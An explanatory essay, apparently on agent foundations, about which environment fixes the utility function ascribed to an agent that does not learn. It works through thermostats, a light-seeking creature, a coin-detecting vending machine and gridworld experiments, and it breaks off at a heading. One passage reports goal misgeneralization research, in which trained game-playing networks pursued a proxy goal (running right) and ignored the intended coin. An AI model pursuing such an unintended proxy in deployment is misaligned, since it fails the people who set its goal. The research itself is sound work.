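# Which environment fixes the utility function of an agent that does not learn

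## Agents that do not learn, and what it means to give them a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. Economists use such functions to describe buyers and sellers, and decision theorists use them to describe anything that chooses. Only the order and relative spacing of the numbers matter, so doubling them all or adding ten to each leaves the preferences unchanged. An outcome can be as small as a warm room or as large as an entire history of the world, as in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015).

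People can attribute a utility function to a system even if nobody wrote one into it. Saying that a thermostat prefers a warm room, for example, is a utility attribution, a claim that a given system has a given utility function. If the system learns, experiments can test the claim. Testing is harder if the system does not learn, because it keeps doing the same thing whatever the outcome. In a different environment, the same behaviour produces a different outcome, so it is unclear which outcome the behaviour was for. The answer seems to depend on the environment in which one judges the behaviour.

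### Policies, memory and learning

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has received so far to what it does next. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) defines this mathematically for a system with a finite set of inputs and a finite set of actions. At each time step, the policy gives every action a probability, which may depend only on what has happened so far. Two machines that respond in the same way have the same policy, even if their internal mechanisms differ. A policy also specifies what the system would do given inputs that never arrive.

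A non-learning agent is a system whose rule for turning inputs into actions does not change with experience. People have long disputed whether something as simple as a thermostat should be called an agent. McGregor and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only whether a system behaves as if it were one.

An agent that does not learn can still be quite responsive. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, grade systems separately by how they produce actions and how they adapt. A thermostat merely reacts to the present temperature by switching the heater on or off. A self-driving car keeps a running estimate of its own position and speed, so its response to one camera image depends on earlier images. The car can have this short-term memory without changing its rule for choosing actions. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp settings after each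 success or failure does change its rule, so it learns.

Memory and learning are harder to separate than these examples suggest. A rule that takes the whole history as input can describe how the gripper behaves throughout its training. "After forty dropped cups, grip harder" is a fixed rule, so every learner is formally a fixed policy with a long memory. A learner differs from other agents with memory in that it gathers evidence about the effects of its actions and acts differently because of it. A thermostat that logged last week's temperatures but kept switching at the same threshold would have a memory and still not learn. Large language models fall in between, since they adjust to the conversation so far while their parameters stay fixed.

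### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when to credit a system with beliefs and desires, first in *Intentional Systems* (1971). One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to take this stance, and its procedure considers the object's place in the world before assigning it any desires. One decides to treat the object as rational and works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then works out its desires on the same grounds and predicts that it will further those desires in light of its beliefs.

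Dennett's simplest example is the thermostat. Half in jest, he grants it about six beliefs (the room is too cold, the boiler is on) and fewer desires. He then takes most of this back, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it registers something as too much one way or the other and responds. If the same control mechanism were attached to other inputs and outputs, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is a belief about a particular boiler because somebody connected it to that boiler.

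Richer systems are harder to move around in this way. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes. Unlike the plain thermostat, a rich enough system also registers a change of surroundings and shifts into a state that suits the new ones.

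In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2006) imagines a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees Celsius and asks whether people who open the windows to the cold air violate its preference. He is inclined to say they do, but to such an extremely small degree that he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds. The question assumes that the preference is about the temperature of the room. If the preference is to run the heater whenever the sensor is cold, opening the windows does not violate it, because the heater still runs whenever the sensor is cold.

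In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks it is false to say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and this single mechanism explains everything the goal was supposed to explain. He holds that in such a case the mechanical account should prevail. His "unity condition" allows talk of goals only where it groups together behaviour that no one mechanism explains, as when an animal gets food by digging, climbing, leaping and keeping still. The condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, even if nobody has found it, and it can be met to different degrees.

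This is a serious objection to using the thermostat as an example, but it doesn't apply to all agents that do not learn. An animal with a thousand inborn ways of getting food that never changed with experience would easily pass Bennett's test. The thermostat is still useful because it is so simple, as long as we remember that the problem extends to much more complicated things.

### What a learner reveals

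*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) has an example that shows what learning contributes. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The mouse heads right, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Heading left would get it the cheese with probability 0.30.

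So far an observer cannot tell whether the mouse wants the cheese, wants to reach the right-hand square, or is simply disposed to head right. Two experiments can distinguish these possibilities. In one, the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. In the other, the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets worse, so that three times in four the mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it headed for. In both, the mouse needs enough trials to find out what has changed.

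| What the mouse is after | At the start | Cheese moved | Ice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese | right | left | left |
| The right-hand square | right | right | left |
| Heading right | right | right | right |
| Unknown: a fixed rule, "head right" | right | right | right |

A learner's shifts in behaviour narrow down what it was after, but only among the possibilities the experiment was designed to separate (testing for the smell of cheese would need another experiment). The fixed rule gives the same row whatever the experimenter changes, and a mouse that cares only about heading right would give an identical row.

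Kenton and colleagues build their definition of an agent on this difference. Roughly, something counts as an agent if it would switch to another policy once its actions began to have different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not adapt to a wider pipe. An ordinary thermostat isn't one either. If the heater were altered to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat policies produced by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, in the same way, because the training process adapts and the frozen policy generally doesn't. The definition alone doesn't settle whether a system that fails this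 test also lacks preferences.

### The trivial utility function

The last two rows of the table match because any agent can be given a trivial utility function, one that assigns the highest value to whatever the agent does. Any behaviour therefore maximises such a function. A commenter on the forum essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes how to build one. At each step, the action the agent will actually take is assigned utility 1 and every other action 0, and the agent chooses the action with the highest utility. For the thermostat, the function assigns 1 to switching on below 22.5 degrees and to switching off above it. A broken thermostat that never switches on also maximises a utility function, one that assigns 1 to never switching on.

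Another commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not decisions. That is how the term is ordinarily used, but the trick still works if outcomes are whole histories of the world. Those histories include the agent's actions, so a utility function can score them by those actions alone.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy is deterministic (it leaves nothing to chance) if and only if it is the uniquely best policy for some combination of goal and environment. For any deterministic policy, we can construct an environment and goal where any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible, so no other policy does as well. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those does just as well, so it cannot be uniquely best. Observing behaviour therefore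 cannot distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't. McGregor, timorl and Virgo suspect that explaining a real agent in this way is rarely if ever useful, but they acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another.

Ranking utility functions requires some other criterion, and Dennett's is whether the attribution helps us predict behaviour. He points out that a lectern behaves just as it should if it believed itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. The attribution is empty because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. The trivial utility function has the same fault, since one must know the action before assigning its utility. Without some requirement like this, as the blogger niplav (2023) complains, every physical system has preferences and any system in equilibrium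 has satisfied them.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume it pursues a given utility function, more or less competently, than if we guess at random. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model in which the mouse wants cheese but sometimes errs has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 for wanting cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

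A trivial utility function that rewards a policy's own actions still gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. They exclude actions from what the utility function may reward, but one could instead penalise complicated utility functions. The penalty works well for a versatile system, whose trivial function has to list thousands of separate responses, while "get the cheese" takes three words. It does much less for a thermostat, because "heater on below 22.5 degrees" is about as short as "room at 22.5 degrees". Kenton and colleagues raise a similar objection to measures based on compression: when only a few behaviours are possible, a policy's own description is already so short that no goal can shorten it.

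If the utility function leaves out actions, it has to depend on results, and results depend on the system's environment. Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment of interest, so avoiding triviality this way brings back the question of which environment to use.

### What "the environment" has to specify

The reference environment is the environment, or weighted set of environments, in which we judge a policy when we attribute a utility function to it. Naming a place is not enough to specify the reference environment.

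The environment has to include the laws that link actions to results. The thermostat's switching brings a cold room back to 22.5 degrees when the thermostat is wired to a heater, but the same switching would make the room colder with a cooler. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually take these laws as given and look only for the goal. McGregor and colleagues let both the laws and the goal vary, and find that they can't easily separate the two.

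Starting conditions also affect which utility function fits an agent's behaviour. In a house that starts and stays warm, a working thermostat never turns the heater on, so its behaviour fits a preference for saving fuel. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

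What counts as an agent's action also depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and the world. If the boiler is outside the thermostat, the thermostat's action is closing a circuit and the heat is a result, but if the boiler is part of the agent, giving off heat is itself the action. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and cites an earlier result that even the best policy can depend on which boundary one chooses.

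The last thing to specify is the time span. A thermostat attached to a small oil tank produces a warm room over an evening, but an empty tank and a cold room over a winter with no deliveries. Its behaviour alone does not determine which span to use. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a later state only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the earlier state as for pursuing the later one.

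There are several candidates for the reference environment, the simplest being the environment the agent is in now. For an artefact, another candidate is the environment its maker intended it to work in. For an organism, another is the selective environment, meaning the past conditions under which natural selection favoured the trait in question. A more abstract proposal is to judge the policy in all possible environments, weighting each by a prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing any evidence. On one view, no environment fixes the utility function, because an agent that does not learn has no preferences at all.

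## How the attributed utility changes with the environment

To find out how much the choice of reference environment matters, we need a method for deriving a utility function from an agent. Oesterheld gives an explicit method that applies Bayes' theorem, with the agent as the evidence and the utility functions it might have as the hypotheses.

### A formula for inferring goals

The formula is:

P(u|a) = P(a|u) × P(u) / P(a)

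Here a is the agent and u is a utility function. In the original version, the world is a cellular automaton, a simulation made of cells that change state by fixed rules, and the agent is a "structure", a pattern of states across some of the cells. The simpler notation with a comes from *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018). Both versions also attach a time step to the agent. Without it, identical structures at different times would have the same utility function, so neither could care about its own fate without caring equally about the other's. The examples below don't depend on the time step, so we omit it.

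P(u) is the prior probability of the utility function, or how plausible it is as a goal before we look at the agent. Oesterheld suggests a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a utility function less probability the more symbols it takes to write down. This penalizes utility functions tailored to one agent, including trivial ones. He accepts that the choice of prior is ultimately subjective.

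The likelihood, P(a|u), is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick the structure a. It is high if a is good at maximising u, but it falls if many other structures would do just as well, because the chooser then has little reason to pick a in particular. Nearly everything increases entropy, to take the standard example, so an organism's doing so is poor evidence that it wants to.

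P(a) is the overall probability that the chooser picks a, whatever the goal. We get it by multiplying P(a|u) by P(u) for every utility function u and adding up the results. Dividing by P(a) makes the final probabilities sum to 1. This assumes that exactly one utility function is right, so even a meaningless lump of matter must have one. Oesterheld expects the most probable ones for such a lump to be constant utility functions, which value every history equally and so amount to not caring. He notes that one could instead let a structure have several utility functions or none, as a patient can have several diseases or none.

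The posterior P(u|a) is the probability of the utility function u given the agent a. Interpreting this probability is harder, because Oesterheld argues that a purely physical world contains only the structure and no further fact about its "true intentions". He therefore treats the claim that u is the goal of a as equivalent to the claim that some entity chose a to maximise u. The second claim is easier to calculate with because it describes a process that could have produced the agent.

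The chooser is hypothetical, so the formula applies even to a structure that nobody chose. This makes the formula useful for agents that don't learn, because the chooser is sensitive to consequences even though the agent isn't. The thermostat's designers play the same role in Kenton and colleagues' account.

### Where the environment enters

The formula has no symbol for the environment, but P(a|u) depends on the environment in which the chooser expects the agent to operate. For example, whether a thermostat is a good choice for someone who wants a warm room depends on what the thermostat is wired to.

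Oesterheld motivates the formula informally by suggesting that we might put a very odd organism into different environments and see what it does to them. If the organism increases some utility function in several of them, that function seems to capture part of what it wants. The formula replaces this series of trials with a single number. In the cellular automaton, the chooser decides what to put in one group of cells at one moment, and the best choice depends on the contents of all the other cells. Oesterheld doesn't specify whether the chooser knows those contents. If it does, it judges the agent by its actual surroundings, but if it knows only the laws, it has to assign probabilities to all the contents the laws allow.

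Besides leaving the environment unspecified, the proposal includes no specific model of behaviour, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. Oesterheld himself says that a full definition of P(a|u) seems to require a settled theory of rational choice. Philosophers still disagree about that theory, notably over whether a rational agent should weigh only what its acts cause or also what they are evidence for. Settling that dispute still wouldn't tell us whether to evaluate the thermostat with a heater or a cooler.

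The same dependence appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) warns that a wrong model of the dynamics, meaning how actions lead to results, can make the inferred reward wrong. It sets out to estimate the agent's reward, the real dynamics and the dynamics the agent believes in. The real and believed dynamics can differ, as when a driver brakes too late on ice because she thinks the road is dry. If we assumed she knew about the ice, we might wrongly infer that she wanted to skid.

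The hypothetical chooser can be mistaken in this way even though the agent, which has no beliefs of its own, can't be. The formula doesn't require the chooser's expectations to match the world in which the agent ends up. McGregor and colleagues separate the two completely by leaving the true environment out of their framework.

### A creature that always moves towards light

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A creature always moves towards light, and its goal might be to reach open sky, to be near light, or to touch a hot surface. Before looking at the creature, we give these goals probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

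The chooser picks between two creatures, one that always moves towards light and one that always moves towards dark. We also need a rationality model, an assumption about how well an agent pursues its utility function and what errors it makes. With probability 0.9, the chooser picks the creature that better serves the goal. If both serve it equally well, the chooser picks each with probability 0.5.

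Suppose first that the chooser expects a moonlit field, where moving towards the light leads out under the open sky and nothing is hot. A chooser who wants sky picks the light-seeker with probability 0.9, and so does one who wants nearness to light. A chooser who wants a hot surface can't get one either way, so picks the light-seeker with probability 0.5. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.405, 0.405 and 0.05, which add up to 0.86. Dividing each by 0.86 gives posteriors of 0.47 for sky, 0.47 for nearness to light and 0.06 for a hot surface.

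Now suppose the chooser expects a room where the only light is a hot lamp and the dark side leads out to the sky. Someone who wants sky should now pick the dark-seeker, and picks the light-seeker only by mistake, with probability 0.1. Someone with either of the other two goals should pick the light-seeker. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.045, 0.405 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives posteriors of 0.08, 0.75 and 0.17.

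| Goal | Prior | P(a\|u), field | Posterior, field | P(a\|u), lamp room | Posterior, lamp room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Nearness to light | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Touching a hot surface | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

Both calculations use the same creature, priors and rationality model, but open sky falls from joint first place to last. The hot surface, which seemed very unlikely in the field, becomes twice as probable as open sky.

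Nearness to light fits the behaviour well in both places because moving towards light brings the creature nearer to light almost anywhere. This goal nearly restates the behaviour, as a trivial utility function does, so it is hard to refute and only a low prior can make it improbable. If we think open sky is a much more natural goal, and set the priors at 0.70 for sky, 0.20 for light and 0.10 for heat, the posteriors in the field are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. In the lamp room they are 0.21, 0.53 and 0.26, so with these priors the most probable goal changes from sky to light.

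The more rational we assume the chooser to be, the more an error about the environment changes the posteriors. If the chooser picks the better creature 99% of the time, open sky has a posterior probability below 1% in the lamp room, given the original priors. If the chooser always picks at random, the posteriors equal the priors in both places, because the choice provides no evidence.

The environment that best predicts the creature's behaviour is one in which that behaviour suits every goal, so it can't help us tell the goals apart. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame of reference. By that principle the field is better than the lamp room, because a chooser who expects the field picks the light-seeker with probability 0.86, compared with 0.54 for the lamp room. A sunny ledge, where the light leads to open sky and also to a rock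 baked hot by the sun, is better still. The light-seeker is the best choice there under all three goals, so the probability is 0.9, the highest this chooser can reach. The posteriors on the ledge are therefore 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the same as the priors.

The attributed utility also depends on the environment when MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score is used instead of Bayes' theorem. For nearness to light, the creature scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, in both the field and the lamp room. For touching a hot surface, it scores 0 in the field, where it can't affect the outcome, and 0.69 in the lamp room. For open sky, it scores 0.69 in both places, because the score is as high for reliably doing the worst thing as for reliably doing the best, on the grounds that neither looks like an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that makes the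 score negative when a policy does worse than chance. In that version, the creature's score for open sky is 0.69 in the field and −0.69 in the lamp room.

A footnote in the economics paper *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) gives a real example of such a goal. It remarks that moths seem to be programmed with a utility for "flying toward the light", presumably because they can't assess the benefits of the resulting contact with other moths. We could also add contact with other moths to the list of goals. A chooser who expected moths to gather at lights would then pick a light-seeker as readily for contact as for light, but one who expected a single moth in an empty house would have no reason to pick it for contact.

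The chooser could also be unsure which environment to expect, which is the case that matters for the proposal to weigh all possible environments.

### Agents and devices

Other formal work makes the environment explicit. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) tests a system paired with a fully specified decision problem, whose true state the system may be unable to see. The system passes if its internal states could be beliefs about that problem and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. The same system might pass with one problem and fail with another.

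Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also include an environment. Unlike Oesterheld, they ask whether goals are a good way to describe a system at all before they ask which utility function it has. They call a system a device if we describe it by its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the function it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so they compare how well each description predicts its behaviour, taking into account how complicated each description is.

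A falling stone is a poor candidate for having goals, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newtonian physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its goal is no simpler to state than its rule. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can describe it as an agent just by saying that it wants to win at Go. An entirely reactive system can therefore be a good candidate for having goals, and many agents that don't learn are entirely reactive.

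Orseau and colleagues compare the two descriptions by building two mixtures, each a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. The device mixture assigns a prior weight to each rule in a large class of input-output rules, then averages the probabilities that the rules assign to the actions the system took.

The agent mixture needs more ingredients. One is an environment, which they write as μ and define as the probability of each observation given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Another is a set of utility functions. For each utility function, they work out the best actions in μ and assume that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. They average over all error rates from 0 to 1 and then over the utility functions. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the device and agent mixtures give to the behaviour, and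 the two start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The experimenters tested this in a gridworld, a small map of squares and walls. A triangle can move up, down, left or right, and red, green, blue and magenta balloons sit at fixed positions. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon. A device responds only to its own last move and to what is on the square in front of it (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The triangle has no program. The experimenters lead it along a path and compute how well each mixture would have predicted that path.

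The results are negative log likelihoods, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Heading straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

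The odds that the circling triangle is a device are hundreds of millions to one. The odds that the triangle heading straight to the balloon is an agent are lower, about 940 to one, because a device with a few simple reactions could have taken the same path. The triangle that went to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favor an agent because hardly anything reaches that balloon by accident. Random moves are hard to predict whether the triangle is a device or an agent.

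The verdicts also depend on which goals are on the list. In another trial, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then changes course and goes to the green one. The device description scores 64.49, and an agent with a single fixed goal scores much worse, at 92.14. When Orseau and colleagues allow agents to change goals along the way, the agent description improves to 30.30, far better than the device description. For the path along the walls, they acknowledge that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think it seems less like an agent once we see that "turn right at a wall" explains everything. They may well be right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. Including it would probably have lowered the figure of 45.55, though perhaps not as far as 20.

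### What a different map would do

μ can be a known environment or a mixture of possible environments that the agent updates as it goes. In the experiments, it is the actual map of the walls and balloons. Orseau and colleagues compute the best move towards each balloon from every square of that map, so every number in the agent column depends on the map. The numbers in the device column depend only on the triangle's moves and what was in front of it at each one. If we change the map but keep the same moves and views, only the agent column changes.

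A small example, worked out with their formulas, shows how much the conclusion can change. A triangle already moving right continues for ten more squares along a corridor one square wide, with the square ahead always empty. The device mixture gives these ten moves a probability of 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. Suppose the red balloon is further to the right and the other three balloons are to the left. For an agent that wants the red balloon, all ten moves were the best available, and averaging over error rates gives them a probability of 1/11. Only one of the four goals fits these moves, so the agent mixture gives them a probability of about 1/44. The odds are 6.5 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, and if it is, it almost certainly wants the red balloon.

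If the red balloon is instead on the left with the others, the triangle still makes the same moves and sees the same empty squares, so the probability of its ten moves if it is a device is still 1/286. But every move is now a mistake for all four goals. Each is one of three possible mistakes, so the agent mixture gives the ten moves a probability of 1/11 × (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 650,000. The odds are now about 2,300 to 1 that the triangle is a device.

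Swapping the red and blue balloons on the first map changes only the goal we attribute to the triangle, from the red balloon to the blue one. The odds in favour of the triangle being an agent remain 6.5 to 1. So the map can determine which utility function we attribute to a system, and sometimes whether we attribute one at all.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), including Orseau, ran related calculations on a 20-by-20 grid in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their list of possible goals included every open square and a marked target, wherever it was. They then generated paths that led to the target's old position after the target had moved. The agent description scored 14.1 and the device description 30, so the method classified the paths as an agent's with near certainty. This was possible because the old position was on the list of goals. With a list containing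 only the marked target, like the list of balloons, the same paths would have looked like a series of mistakes.

Moving the starting point had a bigger effect. Langosco and colleagues imitated a policy that has memorised one route from one start to one goal. From anywhere else, it wanders at random unless it crosses the route, which it then follows to the end. These paths scored 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, giving a probability of about 7% that the system was an agent. From its usual start, the same policy would walk straight to the goal and look as purposeful as the triangle heading for the magenta balloon.

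Langosco and colleagues also found the light-seeking creature's problem in trained neural networks. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the trained network generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. A third possible goal was to reach the wall at the end. They tested this by making the wall permeable, and the network went through it all 114 times it got there. In a maze game, they trained a network to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, leaving out cases where the line was in the way, so colour affected its behaviour more than shape did.

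Changing the environment has two effects in these experiments. First, it exposes the network to new inputs, which reveals parts of its policy that nobody had seen. Until the coin moved, an observer couldn't know that the network would run past it. More testing reveals more of the policy. Second, the same behaviour leads to different results, and this remains true even if we know what the system would do in every situation. We know the light-seeking creature's whole policy from the start, so we can't learn from further observation whether to judge it in the field or in the lamp room.

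## The view that the present or the intended environment counts

The light-seeking creature seemed to want different things in the moonlit field and in the lamp room. The simplest way to choose between these apparent wants is to judge the creature by what it does in the environment it is in now.

### The case for the present environment

An observer can judge a system in its present environment without knowing its past. Someone who finds an unlabelled controller in the basement of an old house can watch which valves it opens and what happens to the water. They don't have to find out who installed it or why, which may no longer be possible.

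The present environment is also the one that matters for predicting what the agent will bring about. A visitor to the lamp room who believes that the creature wants open sky will wait for it at the dark end, by the way out, while it burns itself on the lamp. The visitor could avoid this mistake without mentioning goals, using only the rule "move towards light" and a plan of the room. But people often know a complicated system's goal and not its rule. For example, most of us can predict that a strong chess program will beat us, even though we couldn't predict its moves.

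Another argument starts from two thermostats that are identical atom for atom, mounted side by side on one wall and connected to the same heater. An engineer designed one, and the other came together by accident in a scrapyard. Both will affect the room in exactly the same way, so it seems odd to say that only one of them wants the room warm. Philosophers have a parallel dispute about what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* names Jerry Fodor as someone who thinks a creature's internal state and current surroundings are enough, while others also require the right kind of past.

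### Agents that can hardly fail

If a system's goal is whatever it now achieves, it can't fail. A broken thermostat in a freezing house would have a freezing house as its goal, and would be achieving it. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives a similar example about the functions of biological traits. Someone leaves their office to buy painkillers for a headache, and a bomb destroys the office while they are out. The headache saved their life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches.

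Someone who holds that the present environment counts doesn't have to accept anything this crude. Orseau and colleagues judged their triangle on the actual map and still found that it wasted thirty steps on its way to the blue balloon. The view is compatible with occasional failures like this, but regular failures are harder to reconcile with it, as the example of a coin-operated machine shows.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes the "two-bitser", a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a state he labels Q, which we might translate as "this is a genuine US quarter". The device sometimes rejects good quarters, and it reliably accepts certain slugs, worthless discs that resemble a quarter in the respects it can detect. Dennett thinks it is a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector only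 because the people who design, build, own and use it want quarters.

Behaviour alone doesn't support that description. Suppose the device accepts 990 quarters and 10 slugs in a year. One hypothesis is that its goal is to collect quarters and that it errs at some unknown rate. Another is that its goal is to collect any disc of the right weight and size, again with an unknown error rate. If we average over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, the year's behaviour is about 2.6 × 10²³ times as probable under the second hypothesis, because the device then made no errors. Even if a simplicity prior favours the first hypothesis, it is unlikely to outweigh that difference.

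A fairer comparison would take into account what the device can detect. If it cannot tell slugs from quarters, and 99 discs in 100 are quarters, accepting every disc is the best way to collect quarters, as long as a slug costs the owner less than 99 times what a quarter brings in. Both hypotheses then predict the behaviour equally well, and accepting a slug can count as a mistake. But this works only while slugs are rare. If nine discs in ten were slugs, and each cost as much as a quarter brings in, accepting them all would be a poor way to collect quarters. We would then have to stop attributing the goal of collecting quarters to the device, even though the owner would have the most reason to say it was failing.

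### The two-bitser in Panama

The other main objection is that this view makes an agent's goals change whenever somebody moves it. Dennett imagines moving a two-bitser to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 look different from US quarters, but American mints struck them from the same stock, and ordinary vending machines cannot tell them apart. The two-bitser goes into the same physical state as before when it accepts a coin, but it is now supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

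Dennett judges the machine's first acceptance of a Panamanian coin by how the machine got to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it for its ability to detect balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, because detecting balboas is now its job. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but the locals may soon put it to use, and from then on its acceptances are about balboas.

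| What the machine accepts | Judged by its surroundings | Judged by its first maker's purpose | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balboa in the United States | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| Its first balboa in Panama, after the franchise chose it | correct | mistake | correct |
| Its first balboa in Panama, after it arrived by mistake | correct | mistake | neither |

For Dennett, the move to Panama changes the meaning of the state only once somebody there has chosen the machine for a purpose, so the present environment alone does not fix that meaning. He also considers giving the machine a memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the United States. If the franchise chose the machine, the counter makes no difference to the meaning, even if nobody remembers to reset it.

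He concludes that the state has no single true meaning to discover. Nothing inside the machine distinguishes it from one that the Panamanian government had ordered. How best to describe the state is a practical question, and he takes the same view of human beings.

Some descriptions of the machine's goal still apply after the move. In both countries it accepts discs of a certain weight and size, and it collects 25 cents for each drink, since a quarter-balboa is worth 25 cents at the official exchange rate. A supporter of the present environment could say that payment was the goal all along and that nothing important changed. But this reply depends on the coincidence that the two coins have the same value. In a country where children used identical discs as toy money, the machine would be giving drinks away.

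Another reply is that the relevant environment is the one the system is normally in, so a weekend in Panama doesn't count. But what is normal depends on the system's past, and the view was meant to avoid relying on history. The reply would also need to specify how long a system must be in a place before that place counts as normal. Dennett asks how long a track record the machine needs before it becomes a balboa-detector, but gives no figure.

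### The designer's distribution of environments

Judging the machine in the environment its maker intended avoids both objections. Accepting a slug is still a mistake however common slugs become, and shipping the machine abroad doesn't change what it is for.

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a definition that makes this idea precise. They write f for the agent's policy. An environment E consists of a set of states, one of which is the starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. Running f in E produces one history of states, which they write as effects(f, E). If U is a utility function over such histories, the value of the agent in that environment is

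V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

A designer usually doesn't know exactly where the agent will operate. If **E** is the set of environments it might face and p(E) is the probability of each, the agent's value is the average

V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(f, E)

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function U as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. They start with U and look for the best agent. To attribute a utility function to an existing agent, we have to work in the other direction, keeping f and the designer's probabilities fixed and finding which U would have made the agent a good choice.

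Whether an agent looks like a good choice for a goal depends on what we compare it with. No computer can play perfect chess under tournament rules, so every chess program would look like a poor choice for winning if we compared it with perfect play. Russell and Subramanian compare a program only with others that the same machine could run, and call the best of these bounded-optimal. In one of their examples, a machine has procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and bring expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it must act within 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure, although the 7-second one gives better answers. Their main illustration is a mail-sorting machine. Because of such limits, it could send some letters to the wrong bin and still be the best machine its maker could have built for sending letters to the right one, so its errors are not evidence that it has a different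 goal.

### The blue-minimising robot

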